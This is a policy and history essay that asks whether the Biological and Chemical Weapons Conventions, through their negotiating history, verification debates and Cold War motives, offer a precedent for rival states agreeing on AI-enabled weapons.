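# The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions as Precedents for Agreement on AI-Enabled Weapons

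## The two conventions and the argument from them to AI

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 are treaties in which nearly all states, including the United States, Russia and China, have promised never to make or keep weapons that work by disease or poison. Some writers on artificial intelligence see these treaties as a precedent. They argue that advanced AI may put weapons of mass casualty within reach of many more people, and that if bitter rivals could agree on biological and chemical weapons out of self-interest, perhaps they can agree on AI for the same reason.

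### The weapons

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants, according to *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Chemical weapons poison their victims. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Hague-based body that inspects compliance with the CWC, groups the main agents by their effects on the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene fill the lungs with fluid, blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways, and blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that the nervous system depends on, so a signalling chemical builds up between nerve cells and overstimulates muscles and glands, and a few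 milligrams of VX can kill.

Unlike a chemical, a living organism can multiply after its release, and this difference matters a good deal for policy. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, like the ricin in castor beans, and they fall under both conventions.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The first general treaty on these weapons, the Geneva Protocol, was much narrower than its successors. Signed on 17 June 1925, it prohibits the "use in war" of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare" (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*). It does not prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling them.

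Even the ban on use bound the parties only "as between themselves", so it did not protect states that had not joined. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), this wording makes the Protocol a contract, which no longer applies once one party breaks it by using the weapons. Many governments said this explicitly when they ratified. France declared in May 1926 that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies failed to observe it, and the Netherlands and the United States later entered reservations too. NTI therefore describes the Protocol as generally an agreement not to use these weapons first. It also classes the Protocol as a rule of warfare rather than arms control, which is why the text has no provisions for checking compliance.

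A no-first-use rule of this sort gives each party a reason to keep an arsenal ready, because the victim's ability to reply in kind is the main deterrent to a violation. The Protocol could therefore coexist with large stockpiles.

The two later conventions banned stockpiles. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 current states parties and four states that have signed without ratifying, and calls the treaty the first multilateral ban on an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I the parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, which rules out retaliation as an excuse. Article II obliges them to destroy what they have or divert it to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to transfer the weapons or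 help anyone else get them, and Article IV requires each state to prevent such activity on its own territory. Article XIII allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, counts 193 parties, the same number as in the OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). Israel has signed but not ratified the convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it.

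Both treaties cover dual-use materials, which have both peaceful and hostile uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and vaccine researchers need live pathogens. A fixed list of forbidden substances would either outlaw ordinary industry and medicine or miss newly invented agents. Both treaties therefore use the general purpose criterion, under which an agent's legality depends on the purpose for which someone holds it. The BWC forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that no protective or other peaceful purpose can justify. The CWC treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a chemical from which someone can make a toxic one), as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose and keeps a type and amount that fit it. The CWC's three lists of chemicals, called "schedules", guide inspections but do not limit the ban. As OPCW explains, a chemical that appears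 on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone intends it as one. Anyone checking compliance must therefore judge purpose as well as substance, and purpose is harder to observe.

The CWC has an inspectorate, but the BWC does not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for lessons about AI, describes the OPCW's power to send inspectors to any CWC member state. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) that the BWC still has no way to verify compliance.

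### The argument

The best-known statement of the argument from these weapons to AI is a single paragraph in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a long paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They write that the United States worked with Moscow and Beijing over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "not from altruism but from self-preservation". They suggest that if Washington began to treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, Beijing might do the same. They compare this with the American wish that Russia should keep track of its fissile material, because "no one gains from letting these capabilities slip into uncertain hands".

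Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to fissile material. Both take an intricate industrial process to produce. The quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb, and they argue that the quantity of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can count and track them, which they cannot do with ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues go on to propose controls on chips and on the release of the most dangerous models.

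Spelled out, and with attention to the two conventions, the argument has four premises:

1. Bitter rivals made agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and have largely kept them.
2. They did so from self-interest.
3. That self-interest includes keeping the weapons from terrorists.
4. Advanced AI presents the same incentives.

Therefore rivals can agree on AI.

This is an argument from precedent, so true premises would make the conclusion more likely, not certain. Some of the premises are also less precise than they look. The claim that the conventions have been "largely kept" must allow for a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed, and Syria's use of chemical weapons. Wasil and colleagues record both as non-compliance.

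The second premise gives the argument much of its appeal. If the conventions had depended on goodwill, they would be a poor guide to relations between Washington and Beijing, which have little of it. But "self-interest" covers very different motives. A government may give up a weapon because it fears what others could do with it, or because its own generals never found much use for it. Only the first motive gives much encouragement about a technology that generals badly want.

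The bodies responsible for these treaties clearly worry about terrorists today. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists state programmes as one route by which the weapons could return, along with non-state actors (people or groups who act without a state's authority), including terrorist groups, criminal groups and lone individuals. The third premise, however, is a claim about whether the same worry moved the governments that negotiated the treaties. That is a separate historical question, though present concern about terrorists makes the premise easy to accept.

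The argument probably depends most on its fourth premise. The weapons at issue might be called AI-enabled superweapons, meaning weapons of mass or strategic effect that advanced AI either makes possible for the first time or puts within reach of people who could not otherwise have them. Governments view these two kinds quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of each. AI might let a navy find an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would give an enormous advantage to the first state to do it. It might also guide a small group through the design of a lethal pathogen, which would benefit hardly any government.

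A broader objection is that AI is the wrong sort of thing to compare with a weapon. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports a common complaint that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. The complaint applies about equally to comparisons with nerve gas. Hatz replies that analogies can be useful without close similarity, because they supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make ambitious proposals discussable. That seems right as a defence of studying the history, but it gives little support to premise 4, which is itself a claim of similarity, that the incentives are the same.

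Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were already vulnerable to each other and found that both would gain from stopping the weapons' further spread. They think a similar basis for agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean and what they would gain from collective restraint. On this view, self-interest is not enough by itself, because rivals also have to see their interests in the same way at the same time.

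### Restraint and denial

"Rivals can agree on AI" can refer to two kinds of agreement. In a restraint agreement, rivals limit or give up a weapon that they could have themselves. For example, in Article I of the BWC, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to have no biological weapons. In a denial agreement, rivals prevent third parties, such as terrorists, from getting a weapon or the means to make it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Nunn–Lugar programme, which the United States began after the Soviet collapse, when enriched uranium and chemical weapons lay poorly guarded in Russia. The programme served both countries without requiring either to stop being a nuclear power.

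People confuse restraint with denial partly because the treaties contain both. Articles I and II of the BWC are restraint, while Articles III and IV, which cover transfers and policing a state's own territory, are largely denial. Someone who cites the BWC as a precedent may mean either pair.

The two kinds of agreement create different temptations to cheat, however. Under a restraint agreement, a state may do best if its rival disarms and it secretly does not, so each side needs a way to verify that the other is complying. Under a denial agreement, a state has much less to gain from a secret breach. A government that lets a terrorist group obtain a pathogen gains no advantage over its rival and may be the group's first victim. Denial is more likely to fail because governments are careless, because it is expensive, or because some government wants to arm a proxy. A single lax country can also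 defeat the efforts of all the others, since terrorists need only one supplier.

If the conclusion is about denial, premise 3 directly supplies the motive. Washington and Beijing both fear an engineered plague, so both have reason to keep the tools for making one away from people who would use them. But the two conventions are an awkward precedent for denial, because their central promises are promises of restraint.

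If the conclusion is about restraint, the precedent fits well, but fear of terrorists no longer works as the motive. That fear gives a state a reason to guard its most dangerous AI closely, but not obviously a reason to go without it. The argument would need a further premise, that no state can possess such a system for long without it leaking. This is not absurd, since thieves can copy a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the system) like any other file. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on it. They consider it implausible to secure weights against the most capable states, and aim instead for security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations.

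They also reject proposals that the powers halt AI development when a system shows hazardous abilities. They write that militaries want exactly those abilities, which makes reciprocal restraint "implausible", and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They rely instead on the threat of sabotage to deter rivals from their most dangerous projects. They allow that the powers might one day develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, but they place this in a period of economic growth and détente. So anyone who quotes their line about self-preservation in support of an early treaty limiting American and Chinese AI is going further than they do.

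Hendrycks and colleagues do not rank the two conventions equally, even for denial. Their chart of policy options places the BWC under "low control", in the same column as releasing AI without restrictions, and the OPCW under "medium control", the column they recommend. Elsewhere they invoke the BWC as a model for an international ban on publishing the weights of AI systems with the skill of an expert virologist. The "rogue actors" they want to keep such systems from include small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. Washington and Beijing may have less common interest in denying these systems to pariah states, since they would not necessarily agree on which states are pariahs.

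## How the Biological Weapons Convention was reached

The Biological Weapons Convention began with a British suggestion to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had covered together. On 6 August 1968 Britain submitted a working paper on microbiological warfare alone to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a Geneva forum where the two Cold War blocs and a group of non-aligned states negotiated on arms control. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (The Press, 1971) reported that Britain wanted to ban biological weapons first and promise further talks on gases, which looked more complicated.

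Britain had submitted a full draft convention by 26 August 1969. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later reviewed its terms in a memorandum, *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons* (1971). The draft banned both use and possession. It gave nobody a right to inspect suspicious sites and left UN bodies to investigate complaints.

The Soviet Union refused to separate chemical from biological weapons. It and its allies had a 1969 draft treaty that covered both, and many non-aligned states also preferred a single treaty. The United States could not respond because it had no settled policy on either. Its ambassador to the UN, Charles Yost, warned Kissinger that autumn that his delegation would face considerable difficulties until it had a policy. His letter appears in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological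 Weapons Convention*, a guide to the papers on the subject in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published diplomatic record.

### The American review

The review that produced a policy started with a request from Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense. On 30 April 1969 he asked Kissinger for an immediate study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers. On the same day Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, briefed senators on the weapons in a closed session. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), records its chairman, J. William Fulbright, admitting that he knew very little about the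 subject. The executive branch may not have been much better informed. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 2001) states that policy makers had not examined the biological programme for fifteen years.

Nixon ordered the study on 28 May. The Pentagon was late with its part, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October. The National Security Council staff summarized the results in ten pages for a meeting of senior officials on 30 October. They set out four possible policies on biological weapons: keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that incapacitate, keep research into both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone. The Pentagon's civilian leaders recommended the last, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

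The staff's case rested mainly on military utility, meaning what a weapon adds to a country's existing capabilities. The staff thought the value of lethal biological weapons was "highly doubtful at best", whether for striking first, deterring an enemy's attack, or retaliating in kind.

One of several reasons given was that people infected by a biological weapon do not fall ill at once. Meselson told the senators that symptoms would take between one and a few days to appear, which is why planners did not generally consider the weapons for battlefield use. The delay is an even greater problem for retaliation, because a government would first have to recognise an outbreak as an attack and work out who was responsible, then deliver its own weapons and wait again while the disease incubated in the enemy population.

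The effects were also hard to predict or confine. A small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and nobody could be confident of keeping it inside even a large target area. Military planners had tried to limit the spread by choosing diseases they believed did not pass from person to person, but Meselson warned that nobody was absolutely sure of this.

The United States also had nuclear weapons. The staff described lethal biological weapons as weapons against whole populations, which would probably be redundant beside the nuclear arsenal in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. Incapacitating agents looked useful only for striking first at an unprepared and unsophisticated enemy that could not escalate.

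The staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make biological agents, and that a clandestine attack could kill a large part of the American population. But an American arsenal would not help much, since the government would probably fail to identify the attacker. Public health measures and better warning devices were about all the government could offer.

### Nixon's renunciation

Officials at the October meeting sent the main interagency paper back for rewriting. According to the minutes (Nixon Library, 2019), they wanted its eleven issues grouped under biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol. The rewritten paper, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the National Security Council on 10 November, and the council met on 18 November.

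Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), begins by abolishing the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". Laird had been pressing for this since the summer because he thought the term lumped together two separate programmes. The United States would renounce all biological warfare, including the use of agents that only incapacitate. It would dispose of its stocks and confine itself to defensive research, which could include any study of offensive methods needed for defence. It would also associate itself with the principles of the British draft. Nixon did not make these commitments conditional on Soviet action.

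According to Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the United States would have had to oppose the British draft under any policy other than defensive research alone. The notes also contain the argument that, with a research base and the existing factory kept ready, the country could quickly produce agents for offensive use. So at least some of the discussion was about giving up the weapons while keeping the ability to make them again. The eventual decision went further, and Meselson reports that the government destroyed the stocks and ordered the factories dismantled or converted.

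Toxins had features of both chemical and biological weapons, and officials disagreed about how to classify them. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Wampler notes that the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper he sent to Kissinger that January, Meselson (1970) argued that the country would lose nothing important by grouping toxins with biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins in February.

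### How little use were the weapons?

The staff papers support the view that governments agreed to the convention because they had little use for biological weapons. The best evidence for this is probably the weapons that Nixon kept.

The same review covered chemical weapons. Some officials thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter chemical attacks too, but Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Unlike germs, nerve gas works fast enough to matter in a battle. Meselson told the senators that sarin kills within seconds. When a side can reply with gas, its attacker's troops must also wear masks and heavy clothing, which slow them down as much as the victim's troops. According to the council staff, the Soviet Union had the stronger chemical force in Europe.

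Nixon also exempted tear gas and herbicides from his promise not to use chemical weapons first. American forces were using both in Vietnam, which drew a good deal of foreign criticism. The staff wrote that using tear gas together with lethal weapons made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties.

Usefulness explains the line Nixon drew between biological and chemical weapons much better than revulsion against poison and disease or a wish for good publicity does. Either of those motives would have applied to both kinds of weapon.

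The American programme had gone a long way towards showing that biological weapons worked, which the phrase "little use" can obscure. Meselson writes that in the 1950s the Army planned for anthrax attacks on Soviet cities. To work out how many bombs it would need, it secretly released harmless aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg, whose climate and layout roughly matched those of the targets. The weapon was to be a cluster bomb with 536 bomblets of anthrax slurry. A major series of trials followed in the South Pacific in 1968, with animals as the targets. By then the stockpile included two lethal bacteria, three incapacitating agents and the two toxins. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes Nixon as ending the programme just when it had "reached fruition" after 25 years.

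Meselson concludes that the weapons could have killed people, livestock and crops over large areas, though with "substantial operational uncertainties". A commander cannot predict from trials on animals at sea how many people will fall ill in a particular city on a particular night, so the trials do not answer the staff's complaint that the weapons were unreliable, but an unreliable weapon is not necessarily a weak one. Some officers also saw uses for the weapons. Wampler cites J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run the biological programme and argued in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Kissinger's notes suggest that in 1969 the Joint Chiefs may have wanted incapacitating agents for targets such as amphibious landing areas.

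### Meselson's argument

Meselson's own case for abolition assumed that the weapons would work. He arrived at it in 1963, when he was a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking what went on in one part of a biological weapons facility and learning that it made anthrax spores, because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He quickly decided that the last thing the United States should want was a "super cheap strategic weapon", and he compares the germ programme to finding a way to make hydrogen bombs for a dollar each. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that very few countries could have them, which suited the United States very well.

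Biological weapons are cheap only in relative terms. In another interview, for PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson says that the American programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody has successfully developed a biological weapon without a massive effort. Fort Detrick alone had about 250 buildings and 3,400 staff at the end of the Second World War. But much of that effort went into discovering what worked, and a country that started later could skip some of it. Meselson said in 2001 that the United States was pioneering a technology that others could duplicate "with relative ease". Many states might then be able to threaten destruction on a scale otherwise limited to a few major powers.

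This also explains why a powerful weapon can be of little use to a country that already has thousands of nuclear warheads. An anthrax bomb would add almost nothing to that country's strength, but it could transform the position of a country with no nuclear weapons. The United States therefore stood to gain little from its own research and to lose much if the results spread. In the terms used earlier, Meselson was recommending restraint as a means of denial, although the third parties he had in mind were mostly other states.

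It is hard to say how much this argument influenced Nixon. Meselson and Kissinger had been colleagues at Harvard, and Wampler reports that Meselson sent him studies on the high risk and limited utility of the weapons. Yet neither the staff summary nor Kissinger's notes for the October meeting cont

ains the argument about copying. Both focus on the weapons' doubtful utility, political damage, and keeping open the option of supporting Britain. The staff did observe that the agents were relatively inexpensive and within the reach of most industrial countries, which is most of what Meselson's argument required, but they did not conclude that American research was making the danger worse. The clearest statement of the argument as a reason for the decision is Meselson's own, from three decades later, and he was an advocate as well as a witness. The argument probably helped, but the decision would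 also make sense without it.

### The politics of giving them up

Political motives are much better documented. Wampler writes that the administration felt an urgent need to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had fuelled. The accidental killing of some 6,000 sheep near an Army nerve gas test in Utah in 1968 probably added to that criticism. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to publicize any renunciation widely to overcome the "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that years of inconsistent policy had created. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

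Relations with Moscow were also improving. Talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons had opened in Helsinki eight days before the announcement, and the easing of tension, known as détente, gave both governments a reason to seek more agreements.

These pressures explain why Nixon acted in 1969, and perhaps why he publicized the decision so heavily. They do less to explain why he chose to renounce biological weapons. Much of the foreign criticism concerned tear gas and herbicides, which he kept. The biological renunciation may have appealed to him partly because it was a large, popular gesture that took nothing away from the troops in Vietnam, but this is a guess. The record does show that the council staff rejected a full biological arsenal because it would do unacceptable political damage and bring "no offsetting military advantages". Had the advantages been large, Nixon might have put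 up with the criticism, as he did over tear gas.

### The Soviet reversal

For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union kept insisting that one treaty must cover both chemical and biological weapons. Then, on 30 March 1971, it submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff reported to Kissinger the same day, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, that the text looked very similar to the British draft. A week later, a correspondent at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) wrote to Meselson that the Eastern countries had adopted the British and American view.

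The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had hinted earlier that his government might shift once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Guhin thought part of the reason was that Moscow now expected ratification fairly soon. If so, Moscow was too optimistic. Nixon had sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. As Kissinger explained to President Ford in *Geneva Protocol*, the Foreign Relations Committee strongly supported the Protocol but rejected that reading, and the disagreement delayed ratification for years.

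Guhin, an American official, inferred his explanation on the day of the event, and Soviet motives remain much less clear than American ones. The Soviet Union did have a weapon to give up. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, write that both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s.

Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation, and recommended working from their draft. The main difference from the British text was that the Soviet draft did not ban use. American officials accepted this because a state barred from possessing a weapon could hardly use it, and they asked only for a line in the preamble. They objected more firmly to some clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol already prohibited tear gas and herbicides. They also wanted a standard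 right of withdrawal.

On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted a draft convention to the 25-member Geneva conference, and the Soviet Union submitted another with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania. The two drafts were identical apart from the title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). The next day Senator Edmund Muskie drew the Senate's attention, in *Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), to an article that obliged every party to keep negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons. The article was what remained of the Soviet demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons.

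The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971) attached the draft to its report to the UN General Assembly, and governments began signing the convention in April 1972. The US Senate finally consented to both the convention and the Geneva Protocol in December 1974, shortly before the convention took effect.

China and France did not join the convention until 1984. Both already had nuclear weapons, and China was by then a bitter rival of both the Soviet Union and the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues credit American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on biological weapons, but in 1972 that description fits only the Soviet Union.

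### Why nobody insisted on inspection

Neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for inspectors. Kissinger told Nixon this was acceptable because effective inspection would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons had "questionable utility". He said all agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure the only attainable system, "and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

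The history of one American factory shows why inspections would have been intrusive. During the Second World War the United States built a plant near Terre Haute, Indiana, with twelve 20,000-gallon fermentors, to fill half a million anthrax bombs a month. The war ended before production began, and a few years later the government leased the plant to industry, which used it to make antibiotics. An inspector looking for germ weapons would have to examine such plants across the country, and even then might find only fermentors that could serve either purpose. Neither superpower wanted the other's officials inspecting its laboratories.

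But difficulty alone does not make a complaints procedure adequate. Under the final treaty, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. Officials who feared that Soviet biological weapons could decide a war would hardly have accepted this procedure. Kissinger's "hence" makes sense only because of the remark about utility. He seems to have thought that if the other side cheated, it would acquire a weapon of little value, and the American nuclear deterrent would remain in place.

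The United States was also in an unusual bargaining position because it had already disarmed. Refusing an unverified treaty would not have restored its weapons, and signing one required few further concessions. Kissinger and Secretary of State William Rogers both presented the treaty as a way to bind other countries to a policy that the United States had "already adopted unilaterally". By this reasoning, even a Soviet commitment that could not be verified was better than none.

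The superpowers could accept inspectors when they cared enough about the weapons, at least in a later and friendlier period. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I nuclear treaty let each side keep inspectors permanently at some of the other's facilities, where they could check every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. They conclude that an agreement on AI would probably need effective verification too, because of AI's potential strategic value. The American reasoning in 1971 supports this conclusion. Officials accepted a ban without inspection because they thought they could safely let a rival keep biological weapons, and very few officials in Washington or Beijing would say the same of advanced AI.

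Their reasoning was flawed even for germs. They judged what the Soviet Union would gain from a violation mainly by how useful the weapons were to the United States. The Soviet government judged differently, and it secretly kept and expanded its programme. According to Meselson, former officials of that programme have said they believed Nixon's renunciation was a hoax, meant to hide continuing American work. With no inspectors, the United States had no good way to prove otherwise. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks revelations like this probably added to Soviet suspicion.

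### Rivalry and self-interest in the biological case

The convention supports the premise that bitter rivals can agree to ban a weapon. But it is a weaker example than the treaty's existence suggests, because the two rivals did not each give up a weapon they prized in exchange for the other doing the same. The most important American step came in 1969, when Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The treaty turned that decision into a common rule two and a half years later. The real bargaining was over narrower matters, such as whether the ban had to include chemical weapons and what the text would imply about tear gas.

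Self-interest is easier to establish, at least on the American side. Hardly anything in the staff papers depends on goodwill towards the Soviet Union. The United States had an interest in giving up the weapons mostly because they were unreliable, unnecessary alongside nuclear weapons, and attracting criticism. A government can act on such reasons whatever its rivals do, which made the agreement easy to reach but limits what we can learn from it about weapons that governments badly want.

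Meselson's reason depends on more conditions, and is more interesting as a precedent. A government can accept it and abandon a weapon that works, provided the government is already strong without the weapon and its own research would make the weapon cheaper for everyone else. Nixon's advisers had most of the facts behind this argument, even if it did not decide the matter.

Self-interest may explain equally well why the Soviet Union signed the convention and why it cheated. A government that believed the Americans were lying and knew there would be no inspections had little to lose by signing in 1972.

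## How the Chemical Weapons Convention was reached

The biological convention called for negotiations on chemical weapons, which took another twenty years. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes much of the difficulty to the weapons' military value. Armies had used gas many times, and Western governments would not accept a ban on it without inspectors, although they had accepted a ban on biological weapons without them.

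Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, some 100,000 of them fatal. Italy used it in Abyssinia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Both superpowers later built up large stocks, and the Soviet Union eventually declared up to 50,000 tons of chemical agent. Nobody had a quick way to destroy that much, and neither side wanted to give up its weapons before the other did.

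The civilian chemical industry was another problem. German chemists discovered nerve agents while working on pesticides, and many of the ingredients have ordinary commercial uses. The Soviet bloc at one point proposed banning commercial production of a family of phosphorus compounds used in nerve agents. Western governments refused because the ban would interfere too much with peaceful production. But if companies kept making these chemicals, inspectors would have to visit private factories that held trade secrets.

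In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft modelled on the biological convention, which did not provide for international inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union held bilateral talks from 1976 to 1980. They agreed that a treaty should ban all chemical weapons at once and that one government could ask to inspect a site in another's territory, though the Soviet Union held that the other government could refuse. The talks stopped in 1980 as relations worsened.

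Bernauer is a little sceptical of the official emphasis on verification, since armed forces that valued chemical weapons were reluctant to give them up anyway. Even a sincere demand for very strict inspection can be a convenient way to delay a treaty.

### Inspection at any site

In April 1984 the United States submitted a draft treaty with a much stronger demand. Any party could call for an inspection of another's military or government sites on 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. These visits became known as challenge inspections. The draft let governments refuse inspections of other sites, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private premises from unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union complained that this would leave much of American industry closed to inspectors while state-owned Soviet factories were open. The United States amended the draft in 1986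 to include private plants that supplied the government, but the Soviet Union wanted all private plants covered.

The negotiators in Geneva took the structure of their joint text from the American draft, but they could not agree on the inspections it proposed. In 1986 Britain suggested a compromise that would let a government facing a challenge offer less than full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it.

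The Soviet position changed in August 1987, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. His government later accepted the American version, which was stricter than the British one. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews American diplomats, the lead American negotiator, Allen Holmes, recalls thinking that his Soviet counterpart was "putting me on" when he offered surprise inspections. Secretary of State George Shultz asked Shevardnadze whether Americans could really inspect a suspected laboratory inside the Kremlin, and he replied, "Absolutely." Holmes and Shultz looked at each other in disbelief, and that meeting made little progress.

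Holmes changed his mind after reading a booklet from a Soviet conference on arms control, in which Shevardnadze attacked the "barbarism" of Soviet leaders who had gone on developing chemical weapons. Holmes decided that Shevardnadze was sincere and was fighting his own bureaucracy. The story suggests that at least some of the Americans who demanded the right to inspect anywhere had not expected to get it.

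Moscow backed the offer with other disclosures. It admitted in March 1987 that it had chemical weapons, and said in April that it had stopped making them. In October it showed diplomats from 51 countries around its chemical weapons site at Shikhany. Many people doubted the Soviet Union's declared figure of 50,000 tons, because NATO estimates of the stockpile had run to 300,000 tons and sometimes to 700,000. By the end of 1989, according to Bernauer, the United States had reportedly cut its estimate to about 50,000 tons.

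### Gas in the Iran-Iraq war

While the diplomats argued about inspection, Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and the attacks became frequent in 1984. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. UN investigators repeatedly confirmed the use of gas, but their early reports did not identify Iraq, and the Security Council did very little. In March 1988 a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, caused an international outcry. In May the Council condemned the use of gas, and in August it threatened further measures, including sanctions, against future users.

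The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* says the war sped up the negotiations. It certainly made them seem more urgent, because Iraq had shown that a country without nuclear weapons could build a chemical arsenal, use it to halt an enemy's offensives, and escape serious punishment. Between ten and twenty other countries allegedly had chemical weapons by the end of the decade, though Bernauer warns that most of these allegations were unverified claims from intelligence services.

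The spread of chemical weapons worried both Washington and Moscow. They discussed it in bilateral talks from 1986, and in June 1990 they announced their opposition to it in their *Joint Statement on Non-Proliferation* (1990). One motive for the chemical treaty was therefore to keep the weapons from third parties, meaning other states. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the threat from terrorists remained theoretical until the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Governments had signed the convention two years earlier, but the attack came in time for the American debate about ratifying it.

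In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to restore the authority of the Geneva Protocol. To get everyone to attend, the organisers agreed beforehand not to put Iraq on trial. Several Arab governments would not give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, and they held out through an all-night drafting session. Holmes recalls that the Soviet delegates privately agreed with him but told him they "wouldn't lift a finger" to help. The final declaration did not link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament. Egypt, one of the states most closely involved in that dispute, has still not signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

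### Giving up the stockpiles

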